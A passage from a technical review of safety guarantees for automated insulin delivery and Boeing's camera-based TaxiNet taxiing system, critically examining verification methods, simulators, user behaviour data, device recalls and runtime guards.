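The main simulation covered 72 hours and ten unannounced meals of 25 to 70 g of carbohydrate. In the average patient, glucose stayed within 70 to 180 mg/dL throughout. The paper gives the highest value as 167 mg/dL in one place and 170 mg/dL in another. Glucose also stayed in range for a patient with three times the average insulin sensitivity, without retuning. It stayed in range in a further 300 three-day runs, in which Singh and colleagues varied the patient's parameters by up to 30%, basal levels by 10%, and the size and timing of meals.

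These results are consistent with the theorem but are weak evidence that its conditions held, since a controller can keep glucose in range without meeting them. One comparison controller, which plans ahead using a linear model of the patient, also kept glucose in range 100% of the time in both patients, without such a proof. The test was not trivial, though, because with another controller the sensitive patient's glucose was below 70 for 35% of the time.

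A harder test used a simulator with 13 state variables and six virtual patients. Without meals, glucose was in range 99.65% of the time on average. With three meals of 40, 60 and 40 g, the average was 93.4%. Glucose was above 180 for the remaining 6.6% of the time, about an hour and a half per day, and no patient went below 70. This is good performance clinically, where the target is at least 70% of the time in range. But the theorem guarantees that glucose never leaves the range, and after meals it did so in all six patients, although every meal was smaller than the 70 g ones in the earlier runs. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantee applies only to the three-equation model and that extending it to the 13-variable model is an open problem.

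### Sensor errors in the theorem and in use

The bounds on estimation error are three times the standard deviation that the Kalman filter calculates for its own errors. Singh and colleagues want them to serve as "hard guarantees rather than probabilistic assumptions", but three standard deviations is a probabilistic bound. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 1 in 370 exceeds it. At one reading every five minutes, that happens about once every 31 hours for each estimated quantity.

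The real errors could be worse, because the filter's calculation uses average parameters and its prediction step leaves out meals. *Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties* (Paoletti, Liu and colleagues, 2017) tested an extended Kalman filter with a different insulin controller. Glucose was in the normal range about 44% of the time with that filter, and more than 94% of the time with an estimator that also inferred meals and exercise.

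A larger gap is that none of the six conditions includes Δ_G, the error bound that Singh and colleagues define for glucose. The first stage of the controller uses the true glucose level, as if the sensor were perfect. If a sensor reads 55 mg/dL too low when true glucose is 180, the controller receives a value of 125 and sets its target for insulin action to zero, although the proof relies on the maximum at that point.

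Such errors do occur. In November 2025 Abbott Diabetes Care told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they gave readings below the true glucose level. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's notice *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, falsely low readings over a long period can lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or to skip or delay insulin. By 7 January 2026 Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem. In February 2026 the agency announced that it had placed the recall in its most serious class.

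The recall is unrelated to Singh and colleagues' controller, which they tested only in simulation. It matters because a persistent error differs from the random noise that a standard Kalman filter is designed to handle. Successive readings from a faulty sensor can agree with one another, so taking more of them does not expose the fault. In its notice, the FDA tells patients to use a blood glucose meter when readings do not match their symptoms, which gives them an independent measurement.

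### Exercise and insulin under the skin

The Bergman model has no input for exercise, which makes insulin more effective. In the more detailed model that Paoletti and colleagues use, exercising both legs engages about 25% of muscle mass and multiplies one component of insulin's effect by 1.6. A designer could account for some of this effect by raising the upper limit on P₃, but that would make the fourth condition harder to meet. The controller would then have to allow less leftover insulin at all times, including when the patient is resting.

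Delay is harder to cover with a wider range. In the Bergman equations, the pump's insulin goes straight into the blood, whereas a real pump delivers it under the skin. In Paoletti and colleagues' model, about 80% of the insulin reaches the blood by a slow, two-step route, and each step has a time constant of almost 90 minutes. Insulin therefore keeps entering the blood long after the pump stops, but the proof assumes the blood level starts to fall at once. Singh and colleagues list this delay and the sensor's lag as future work.

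### Meal and exercise patterns learned from records

Paoletti and colleagues replace a single maximum for meals with uncertainty sets learned from data, which give the range of likely carbohydrate intake and exercise for each time of day. Their controller repeatedly plans the next 100 minutes of insulin against the worst combination of intake and exercise in the set, using a 150-minute forecast. It penalizes glucose below the target more than glucose above it.

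To build a set, they sort the recorded values and cut off the extremes at points chosen by a statistical test. The test assumes no particular shape for the distribution, but the records must be independent samples from the distribution that future behaviour will follow. With confidence 1 − α, a constraint satisfied throughout the set will then hold in reality with probability at least 1 − ε.

In their test with US survey data, α and ε were both 0.2, so the guarantee allowed a 20% chance that the set was inadequate and, even if it was adequate, a 20% chance of a worse outcome than planned. The guarantee applies to the controller's cost score, not to whether glucose stays in range. The mathematics also requires the score to be a concave function of the uncertain quantities, which is not obviously true of a nonlinear glucose model.

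The survey covered 8,611 people. A set built from all of them would have allowed almost any eating pattern, so Paoletti and colleagues divided them into ten groups and used a group of 274 people who ate a large breakfast at around 9 am. Glucose in the virtual patients was between 70 and 200 mg/dL more than 93% of the time. The test used synthetic exercise data because the survey's activity data were poor.

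They also tested meals the set did not cover. When meals came an hour later than expected, glucose was in range 99% of the time. When meal size and timing were three to four standard deviations from the mean, just outside the set, time in range fell to 84%, mostly because of high glucose after large meals. A controller with perfect knowledge of the same meals achieved 100%, so the loss came from incomplete information.

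### Guarantees from sampled days

Another approach is to simulate many days and draw a statistical conclusion. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, do this as follows:

1. They draw meal times and sizes from a distribution chosen by the user, simulate each day, and record the margin by which glucose stayed below a limit.
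2. They use half of the days to fit a simple formula that predicts the margin from the meals.
3. They measure the formula's errors on the other half and choose an error d large enough to cover the required share of new cases, such as 95%. This step is conformal inference.
4. If the lowest predicted margin is still positive after subtracting d, they label the whole region of meal patterns safe at the 95% level.

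The guarantee covers a new day drawn from the same distribution and simulated with the same model. It holds on average over all such days, so it could fail much more than 5% of the time for a particular pattern of meals.

Fan and colleagues applied the method to a virtual adolescent eating two to five meals a day, checking only for high glucose. For five meals, they labelled every pattern safe at the 95% level, but 6.6% of the patterns exceeded the limit in their own reference simulations. The sample size may explain the discrepancy. They used ten simulations per region, which left five errors for the third step. With five errors, their formula selects the sixth smallest, which does not exist. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 errors, and so 38 simulations per region.

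Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, write the requirement in probabilistic signal temporal logic, a language for stating how likely a signal is to behave a certain way over time. It requires glucose to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 24 hours with a probability of at least 99.9%, and to fall below 60 with a probability of less than 0.1%. They simulated 1,000 days, varying six characteristics of the patient and the sensor's noise. In patients with very high insulin sensitivity and fast carbohydrate absorption, glucose had a 4.3% probability of exceeding 180. They report that reducing the controller's gain from 0.05 to 0.038 restored safety for all the combinations. They do not explain why this helped, even though a lower gain normally means less insulin for the same rise in glucose.

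This guarantee covers a simulated population in which every value within the plausible range is equally likely, which may not be true of real patients. A thousand days are also too few to support the specified probability of 99.9%. Even if all 1,000 were safe, the formula in *SENTIL* would give a 95% confidence interval that extends down to 99.6%. Raising that lower bound to 99.9% would take about 3,840 days without a failure.

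Shmarov, Bartocci and colleagues (2019) were more cautious in *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*. They wanted a controller that was safe on at least 95% of days, meaning that glucose stayed between 72 and 288 mg/dL. For their best design, the 99% confidence interval for the probability of a safe day ran from 94.2% to 99.2%, and they reported that the design narrowly missed the requirement. They calculated the interval with a solver that accounts for its own numerical error, but the result still depends on the assumptions that meals follow normal distributions and sensor noise is purely random.

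### The UVA/Padova simulator and its virtual patients

Singh, Fan, Quansah and their co-authors tested their methods on versions of the same model, the UVA/Padova simulator. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* reports that the FDA accepted it in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical studies of automated insulin delivery. The original simulator had 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. Its developers created these patients by sampling the model's parameters from distributions for people with type 1 diabetes, and they also simulated sensor and pump errors. Regulators also accept the simulator for preclinical work on some insulin products and glucose sensors, according to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*.

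This is an unusual amount of trust to place in an environment model, since its results can replace experiments on animals, though not trials on people. The review *Diabetes Technology* stresses that good performance in the simulator does not guarantee good performance in patients, but says the simulator is useful for testing extreme situations and ruling out designs that work poorly.

The developers have had to correct the virtual patients. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports that the 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia. The 2013 version therefore changed how insulin acts at low glucose and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The same paper presents a separate virtual population that includes an exercise model.

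Both early versions also left out daily rhythms. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. In real patients, insulin sensitivity changes over the day, and many people's glucose rises in the early morning. The 2017 version added both effects, but not all later studies used it. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients*, for example, used a commercial version without the daily rhythm and acknowledged that this could limit what its simulations of several meals showed.

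Singh and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and Quansah and Bonnah all cite the 2013 equations for their tests. In principle, the range for P₃ in the Glycemic Safety Tube allows insulin sensitivity to change during the day, because the proof uses only the highest and lowest values of P₃. The 13-state tests did not check this, because each virtual patient was as sensitive to insulin at breakfast as at dinner.

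## Insulin delivery when the user does not act as assumed

The Glycemic Safety Tube lets patients eat without telling the controller, but most artificial pancreas systems in use still need users to announce meals. The review *The ‘Designer’ Artificial Pancreas* describes hybrid systems as the most widely used kind. Their users give a larger dose of insulin, called a bolus, for each meal. The hybrid controllers in this section plan doses with a mathematical model of the patient and do not use machine learning, but one group of researchers has trained neural networks to detect unannounced meals.

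Users of a hybrid system have to:

- announce each meal and give the bolus, ideally before eating;
- estimate the carbohydrate in the meal, from which a calculator works out the dose;
- allow for exercise;
- answer alarms, and restart the insulin if an alarm has stopped it;
- replace the sensor, the insulin and the infusion set, which carries insulin under the skin.

When a safety analysis assumes that the user performs each of these actions, the assumption about meal boluses is the easiest to check because the pump records every bolus.

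### Missed and late meal boluses

*Hybrid Closed Loop Overcomes the Impact of Missed or Suboptimal Meal Boluses* (Coutant, Bismuth and colleagues, 2023) analysed 6,817 days of data from 60 French children who were 6 to 12 years old when they joined a trial of the Control-IQ system. The data covered about a month at the end of each of four phases.

| Phase | Days with at least one missed bolus | Days with two or more |
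|---|---|---|
| Pump and sensor, no automation | 12% | 2% |
| Automation in the evening and at night, week 18 | 15% | 2% |
| Automation all day, week 36 | 16% | 4% |
| Automation all day, week 72 | 22% | 6% |

During the trial's two-week run-in, the children missed almost no boluses. Coutant and colleagues therefore took their baseline from a later period, when a software error had forced them to suspend automation. A two-week test would have supported the assumption that users announce their meals, yet by week 72 the assumption was false on more than one day in five on average. The children differed widely, with one missing a bolus on 1% of days and another on 84%. The afternoon snack accounted for 42% of all missed boluses.

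The researchers identified missed boluses by looking for a sharp rise in glucose at a usual mealtime with no matching bolus, so these rates would not include a missed bolus for a snack that raised glucose slowly. Automation made missed boluses easier to spot, because the system's own insulin delivery rose sharply at the same time. But this can't explain the largest increase, from 16% to 22%, which happened between two phases with the same automation. The children were also growing older, which may have contributed.

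Users and their families also changed how they corrected high glucose between meals. Before automation, they gave an average of 0.04 units of insulin per kg of body weight each day for this purpose. With automation, the average rounded to zero, apparently because they left the task to the system. An environment model built from records of people on ordinary pumps would therefore misrepresent how users behave once they get the new device.

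Other studies suggest that both problems also occur outside this trial. *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* found that young users of a hybrid system began with 5.5 carbohydrate boluses a day and gave one to two fewer after 48 months. Their time in range also fell, though poorly adjusted doses may have contributed. The review *Optimal Prandial Timing of Insulin Bolus in Youths with Type 1 Diabetes* cites US survey data from 2010 to 2012 on 3,608 people under 18, of whom about 10% took their insulin during the meal and 24% afterwards. The survey predates hybrid systems, so it shows only that late doses were already common.

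A missed bolus worsens glucose control less with automation than without it. The table gives the estimated share of the day that the children's glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The right-hand column is Coutant and colleagues' estimate for the ordinary pump plus the improvement they reported.

| Missed boluses that day | No automation | Automation all day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 67% |
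| One | 49.5% | 64.5% |
| Two or more | 45% | 62% |

With automation, days with two or more missed boluses were still better than days with no missed boluses on the ordinary pump. The size of the improvement is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 28 percentage points.

Daily averages are a poor measure of glucose after a particular meal. *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm* describes an experiment in which adults in a supervised hotel ate identical meals on different days. After the same lunch, glucose peaked at 180 mg/dL and averaged 141 over four hours with a bolus, compared with a peak of 243 and an average of 192 without one. The researchers also gave 12 people a bolus 30% too large, as if each person had overestimated the carbohydrate in the meal, and ten stayed above 70 mg/dL afterwards.

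Taking a meal bolus late can be more dangerous than skipping it. According to *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy*, a hybrid closed-loop system adds insulin as glucose rises, but the dose calculator may not count that insulin. In a hypothetical example, a meal needs 6 units and the system has already added 2 when the user enters the meal. If the calculator does not count those 2 units, it recommends 6, for a total of 8. If each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, the extra 2 units lower glucose by 80 mg/dL more than intended. The system can compensate by reducing its background insulin, but only to zero. Users are advised to reduce or skip a late bolus.

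If an analyst assumes that users announce a meal either on time or not at all, the model would include the high glucose after a missed bolus but omit the low glucose after a late one.

### A Markov chain of the user's habits

Testers can try only some of the possible sequences of meals, doses and exercise. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS*, point out that a person may use the device for years, so even an unlikely sequence may eventually occur. They propose to model each user's habits as a Markov chain, which lists the states a person can be in and gives the probability of moving from each state to the next. The method would work as follows:

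1. Estimate the probabilities from the user's own records.
2. Use the chain to find the sequences this person is likely to produce.
3. Simulate those sequences with a model of the patient's glucose and check whether it stays in a safe range.

Their main example is a user who exercises hard immediately after eating. The user announced the meal and took the prescribed dose, but exercise raises insulin sensitivity, so the dose is too large. With invented numbers again, a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate needs 6 units if each unit covers 10 g. If exercise makes each unit cover 15 g, the meal needs only 4 units. The extra 2 units could lower glucose by 80 mg/dL or more.

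The chain would show how often to expect exercise straight after a meal. If the user announces four meals a day and exercises straight after 2% of them, it happens about 29 times a year. The chain also reduces the amount of simulation, because five possible activities in each of eight periods give 390,625 different days, and most people's habits cover only a small fraction of them.

But dangerous sequences may be unlikely. Ngabonziza and colleagues therefore suggest adding expert rules, using the records to label each rule as common or rare, and favouring the rare ones when searching for infrequent but critical cases. They also want the simulated patient's insulin sensitivity to change over time, based on that person's data. A simulation with constant sensitivity would not reveal the danger in their example.

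They report no safety experiment with this method, although they cite earlier work by two of them on a similar idea for mobile health applications. One difficulty is that the next state in a Markov chain depends only on the current one, so a chain whose state is just "resting" has no record of a large dose two hours earlier. Adding the time and size of the last dose to each state would fix this, but the number of states would grow quickly, leaving less data for each. Habits also change, as they did in the French trial, so the probabilities would need regular updates.

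A pump's log records meals only when the user announces them, so a Markov chain estimated from it would represent an unannounced lunch as an hour of rest. To learn how often the user skips announcements, the designer first needs a way to detect unannounced meals.

### Detecting a meal that nobody announced

In *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) built a detector for "operational deviations", changes that take a system outside the way its designers meant people to use it. Their data came from a study of stress in people with automated insulin delivery. Five of the 12 participants who completed the study had enough recorded snacks eaten without a bolus for the analysis, 55 snacks in total.

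For each snack, the researchers labelled the glucose and insulin data from 30 minutes before it to two hours after it as an unannounced meal, and the data from the next two and a half hours as no meal. For each period, they computed a grid of numbers, each relating glucose to insulin through the areas under their curves, and turned the grid into a greyscale image. A small neural network, trained separately for each patient, classified the images as meal or no meal.

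| Patient | Snacks | Images per class | Accuracy | F1 score | Meals detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 310 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 51% | 19% |
| 2 | 11 | 290 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 74% | 54% |
| 3 | 18 | 530 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 55% | 35% |
| 4 | 7 | 210 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 51% | 13% |
| 5 | 8 | 215 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 59% | 31% |

The F1 score combines the share of meals detected with the share of alarms that are correct. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the accuracy and F1 score, not figures from the paper, and they assume that the test data contained equal numbers of meal and no-meal images. "False alarms" means the share of no-meal images that the network labelled as meals.

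The networks did somewhat better than guessing, which would give an accuracy of 0.50. But a detector that labelled every image a meal would have an F1 score of 0.67, higher than any of the five networks scored.

Even these results may be too favourable. The 55 snacks yielded 1,555 images per class, or about 28 per snack, and images from one snack probably resemble one another. Ngabonziza and colleagues used 30% of the data for testing, but they do not state whether they kept all the images from a snack in the same set. If they divided the images at random, almost every snack would appear in both sets, because the chance that all 28 of a snack's meal images went into the training set is about 1 in 20,000. A network could then score well by recognising snacks it had already seen. Putting all the images from each snack in one set would prevent this, but it would leave only two snacks for testing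 on patient 4.

The range of examples is also narrow. Every no-meal recording begins two hours after a snack, so the test does not show how the networks would respond to a night's sleep, a workout or a properly announced dinner. The method would also not detect a kind of misuse that nobody had thought of, even though the paper describes its target as "unknown-unknowns", because the researchers had to name the deviation and label examples of it before they could train the networks.

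### Earlier warnings and more false alarms

A detector that waits for two hours of data after a meal warns only after the system has been responding to the glucose rise for some time. Coutant and colleagues identified missed boluses by a rise of more than 100 mg/dL in under an hour, and this rule could allow an earlier warning. They cite an average rise of 55 mg/dL within 30 minutes for a snack of about 10 g of carbohydrate in children of this age. A designer could set the threshold near that figure to get the warning half an hour sooner, but more of the alarms would come from sensor noise, stress or a recovery from low glucose.

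False alarms would outnumber detected meals because most periods contain no unannounced meal. Suppose a monitor checks six periods a day and the user skips one announcement every five days, close to the rate in the last phase of the French trial. Ten days would then include two unannounced meals and 58 other periods. At the rates for patient 4, the monitor would detect one of the two meals and raise about seven false alarms. At the rates for patient 2, it would detect one or two meals and raise about 31 false alarms, so many that few people would keep responding.

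Another approach is to use a context-aware hazard monitor, which checks each dose the controller commands against the current glucose level, its direction and the insulin still active. One unit may be right when glucose is 220 mg/dL and rising, but dangerous when it is 90 and falling. If glucose is 110 and falling by 2 mg/dL per minute, an alarm set at 70 goes off after 20 minutes, when glucose is already low. An alarm set at 90 gives 10 minutes' warning. A rule that combines the level, the rate of fall and the active insulin could give the full 20 minutes' warning, enough time for sugar to start working.

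The context reduces false alarms because the rule does not trigger an alarm when a user's glucose is steady at 105 mg/dL. Some false alarms remain because some falls level off on their own. The context also includes only what the device can measure or the user has entered, so the alarm still goes off if the user noticed the fall and ate some sugar a minute ago without recording it.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. A message to check whether the user has eaten only interrupts them briefly. If the system gives insulin automatically when it detects a meal, a false detection can cause low glucose. If an alarm stops insulin delivery, the user's safety depends on how soon someone responds.

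### The Tandem Mobi recall

In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps and placed it in the agency's most serious class. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reported that the pumps could raise a blockage alarm when insulin was flowing normally. The pump then suspended delivery until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed therapy. By 28 October 2026 Tandem Diabetes had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem.

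Stopping an insulin pump because of a suspected blockage can harm the patient if the alarm is false. The pump then interrupts insulin delivery that was working, and glucose rises until someone responds. Stopping matters less when the blockage is real, because little or no insulin is reaching the patient anyway and the alarm prompts the user to clear it. A less sensitive detector would cause fewer false stops but leave real blockages undetected for longer, which also deprives the patient of insulin.

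The design works only if the user responds promptly every time, including at night and after several false alarms. Newsroom America reports that repeated alarms may interrupt delivery if the user does not deal with them promptly. Its account does not give the number of pumps in use, so the injury count cannot be converted into a rate. It also does not show how long the users took to respond.

Tandem advised customers to remove the affected pumps from use or sale and sent updated instructions for all other Mobi pumps of this type. The new instructions may help users respond sooner, but they also give users more to do in a design that already depended on the user.

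The Mobi had been recalled separately a year earlier, in the same class, because a software fault could make the pump falsely report that its vibration motor had failed, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026), a page that copies FDA records, also lists a speaker fault in another Tandem pump, the t:slim X2. That fault could stop both insulin delivery and audible alerts, so even an attentive user might not know there was a problem to respond to.

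### What fully automatic control would leave to the user

The obvious response to missed boluses is to stop asking users for them. A system that needs no announcements can't fail because the user forgot one, gave a bolus late or misestimated the carbohydrates. Hybrid systems can already cope partly without announcements, as the French children's results on days with missed boluses show. In simulation, Singh and colleagues' controller did much better without any announcements.

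But a controller that waits for glucose to rise responds late. After the unannounced hotel lunch, for example, glucose peaked at 243 mg/dL, although that algorithm expected a bolus. An algorithm designed for unannounced meals might respond more strongly, but with a greater risk of low glucose later. Coutant and colleagues described such algorithms as still under investigation in 2023.

Most of the other tasks would remain. Ngabonziza and colleagues note that glucose sensors expire after about a week, and somebody has to replace them, along with the infusion set and the insulin. Users would also need correct instructions for these tasks. Recall Atlas lists an April 2026 recall over a Czech user guide that wrongly told people to check that the infusion set was connected to their body, so following the guide exactly would have been a mistake.

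Exercise would be a partial exception. A controller can react when glucose starts to fall, but only the user knows about a planned run early enough to reduce insulin beforehand. When glucose is low, someone would still have to notice the warning and eat.

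## An aircraft that steers by camera

TaxiNet is a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. Boeing developed it for an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line while it taxis. The network's estimates are the controller's only source of information about the aircraft's position.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated how likely this system is to steer an aircraft off the taxiway. The 24-layer network takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. The controller steers using these two estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image. The system is safe if the aircraft stays within 8 m of the line and never points more than 35° away from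 it. Păsăreanu's slides *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* report that the network's average errors on 11,108 images were about 1.2 m and 7.9°.

### Why nobody can write down the images

A conventional proof would need an environment model that gives every image the camera might receive from each position. Each image consists of 216,000 numbers, and the images from a single position can vary enormously with the light, the contrast and the skid marks on the ground. No equation describes this variation. An engineer could over-approximate it by allowing any image at all, but some images would make the network give wildly wrong positions, which is the same problem as with the swerving car in rush-hour traffic.

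Tools that verify neural networks usually avoid the problem by starting from one real image and checking all small changes to its pixels. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) notes that researchers have studied robustness to realistic changes less than robustness to such handcrafted ones. One of its benchmarks uses a second neural network to generate distorted versions of an image, and tests whether a classifier labels all of them correctly. The distortion is a shear, which slants the picture and is very different from the effect of rain on a lens.

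### A table in place of the camera and the network

Păsăreanu and colleagues left the images out of the model. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into a few bands.
2. Run the network on images taken from known positions, and count how often it assigns each true band to each estimated band.
3. Convert the counts into probabilities. This table now stands for both the camera and the network.
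4. Combine the table with models of the controller and the aircraft's motion. The result is a Markov chain, and the program PRISM computes the probability that it reaches an unsafe state.

The size of the table depends on the number of bands, so the method works equally well for a network with a thousand parameters or a billion. For heading, the counts gave these results:

| True heading | Images | Estimated as straight | Estimated as left | Estimated as right |
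|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (within about 11.7°) | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The network chose the correct band for 70% of the images. It did much better when the aircraft pointed left than when it pointed right. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may be the reason.

A simplified version of the model, from the companion paper *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), shows how these errors create a risk. It divides the taxiway into left, centre and right bands. If the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead, the controller has a 66% chance of correctly going straight, a 29% chance of turning right and a 5% chance of turning left, based on the published tables for position and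 heading. The right turns happen mostly because the network estimates a straight heading as left.

After the needless right turn, the aircraft is in the right band and pointing right, so it needs to turn left. With a probability of 21%, the controller steers it straight instead, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The chance of both errors happening within two steps is 0.29 × 0.21, or about 6%.

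The full case study uses narrower bands, so the aircraft needs more wrong estimates in a row to leave the taxiway, and the risk over a few steps is lower. Păsăreanu and colleagues published their results only as charts, but a hand calculation from their code gives a probability of about 0.9% of leaving the taxiway within four steps. They argue that a short run is enough because another part of the system plans the route as a series of waypoints, and TaxiNet only steers from one to the next. But a taxi route has many such stretches, and even 0.9% would be far too high for a system in service. At this early stage, Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact figures, and began retraining the network using the tables.

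### Confidence intervals and a guard on the network

The probabilities in the table are estimates from a limited number of images. To allow for this, Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT, which takes the counts behind each probability and computes a confidence interval for the final result. In the charts for four steps, the intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99% lie between 0 and about 4% for leaving the taxiway and between 0 and about 6% for turning too far. FACT could not finish longer runs within two hours, whereas PRISM handled 30 steps in under a tenth of a second.

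The intervals leave out any error that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never estimated a left heading as right in 2,101 images. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3/2,101, or 0.14%, but the calculation treats it as zero.

The team also tested a guard that rejects doubtful outputs. They had searched for patterns in the network's internal values that tended to occur when its estimate was wrong by more than 1 m or 5°. If an image produces one of these patterns, the system discards the estimate and takes another image. After a set number of rejections in a row, it stops operating and hands over to a fail-safe mechanism, such as the pilot.

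Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed the guard, and the network was more accurate on those. With the guard, the same four-step calculation puts the probability of leaving the taxiway at about 0.4%, less than half the earlier figure. The confidence intervals are also narrower.

Two simplifications in the model make the guard look more effective than it would be in practice. The aircraft stays still while the camera takes another image, and each new image has the same 82.1% chance of passing. On a real taxiway, the next image would look much like the last one, so whatever caused the first rejection would probably cause a second.

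### Clear weather and rain

A larger problem is that the table describes only the conditions in which the images were taken. An invented example with two safe states, "centred" and "off-centre", shows how much this can matter. If the network estimates the position correctly, the aircraft stays in the centre or returns to it. If the network is wrong while the aircraft is centred, the aircraft drifts off-centre, and a second error at the next step takes it off the taxiway.

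| | Clear weather | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong estimate when centred | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of a wrong estimate when off-centre | 5% | 30% |
| Chance of leaving the taxiway within 20 steps | 0.9% | 42% |

The aircraft leaves the taxiway after two errors in a row, so the probability of leaving is the product of the two error rates. This is 0.05% in clear weather and 3% in rain, which is 60 times as high. An analyst who measured the error rates in clear weather would report a risk of 0.9%, when the real risk in rain is 42%. Taking more images in clear weather would narrow the confidence interval around 0.9%, even though that figure is wrong for rain.

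This happened with TaxiNet's own data, although the cause was lighting. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. The network output the correct heading band for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. For dark images in which the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network most often output a left heading (621 images, against 499 for the correct answer).

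Watson and colleagues then made a separate table for each condition and computed the probability of an unsafe state over two 20-step stretches. The aircraft had at least a 90% probability of starting centred and straight.

| Light in the two stretches | Probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
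| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table gives a figure that is ten times too high for a bright day and just over half the true value for a dark evening. It effectively picks the lighting at random at every step, but lighting on a real taxiway does not change that way.

Often nobody can predict the order of conditions. For this case, Watson and colleagues proved a bound that holds for any order. If each stretch has an error probability of at most ε, and the aircraft's likely positions after a safe stretch still meet the condition under which ε was calculated, then the probability of an error in k stretches is at most

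1 − (1 − ε)^k.

Watson and colleagues could use ε = 0.01 for bright stretches alone, which gives a bound of about 5% for five stretches, but they needed ε = 0.306 for any mixture of bright and dark, which raises the bound to 84%. This bound is correct but so high that it is mainly useful for showing a designer that the system shouldn't operate in the dark. They advise readers to take the exact probabilities "with a grain of salt".

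The method covers only the conditions on the expert's list, so it would need a third table for rain. It also assumes that the errors at each step depend only on the condition and the aircraft's current state, but a patch of glare can stay in view for several images and cause the same error each time. If one cause produced both errors in the clear-weather example, the chance of two in a row would be 1% instead of 0.05%.

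### A generated camera image with adjustable light

A table of average error rates cannot show that the system is safe for every image within a condition. Researchers have therefore tried replacing the camera with an image generator small enough to verify together with the network. Earlier generators varied their images using random numbers with no physical meaning, so a proof covering a range of those numbers did not correspond to any known range of weather or light.

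Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, built a generator whose inputs are the vehicle's state and a few physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a set range. The verifier can then compute a reachable set that accounts for every combination of values within those ranges, even if the lighting changes at every step. The generator has up to 130 times fewer parameters than earlier generators but reproduced test images more accurately.

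They tested the full method on emergency braking. The method divides the starting states into small cells and tries to settle each one, either by proving it safe or by finding a failure in it. On an existing greyscale benchmark it settled every cell, whereas the best previous verifier had left 38% of the state space undecided. On the colour version, which nobody had verified before, it settled over 80%. These results include cells where the method found a failure, so they don't measure the share of states that are safe.

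This method is probably the strongest of the recent ones for conditions an engineer can name and measure. For aircraft taxiing, Akinwande and colleagues tested only how accurate the generated images were. Their training images came from a simulator, and the guarantee applies to a real vehicle only as far as the generator reproduces what a real camera would record. The proof also covers a condition such as rain only if the generator has an input for it.

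### Working backwards to the weakest assumption

All these methods begin with a description of what the network does. In *Assumption Generation*, Păsăreanu and colleagues instead asked what the network must do for the aircraft to be safe.

They first checked the controller and the aircraft's motion with perfect position estimates and found no errors. Then they let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and computed the weakest assumption, which rules out only the sequences of estimates that lead to an unsafe state. Formally, if M is the model of the controller and aircraft and P is the safety property, the weakest assumption A is the one for which

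M combined with N satisfies P if and only if N satisfies A,

for every possible component N that could supply the estimates. The algorithm has four main steps:

1. Add an error state to M for every violation of P, and hide everything the monitor will be unable to observe.
2. Work backwards from the error states, and mark any earlier state from which an error follows before the network can supply another estimate.
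3. Merge the states that look the same to an observer. If one state in a group is an error, the whole group counts as an error.
4. Delete the errors. The remaining paths are the safe sequences of estimates.

With three position bands and three headings, the network has nine possible outputs, and the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states. The resulting assumption has only seven states. The table below shows four of them, and the other three mirror its last three rows.

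| Aircraft's state | Estimates allowed next |
|---|---|
| Centre, straight (the start) | any |
| Right band, pointing right | only those that make the controller turn left |
| Right band, straight | those that make it turn left or go straight |
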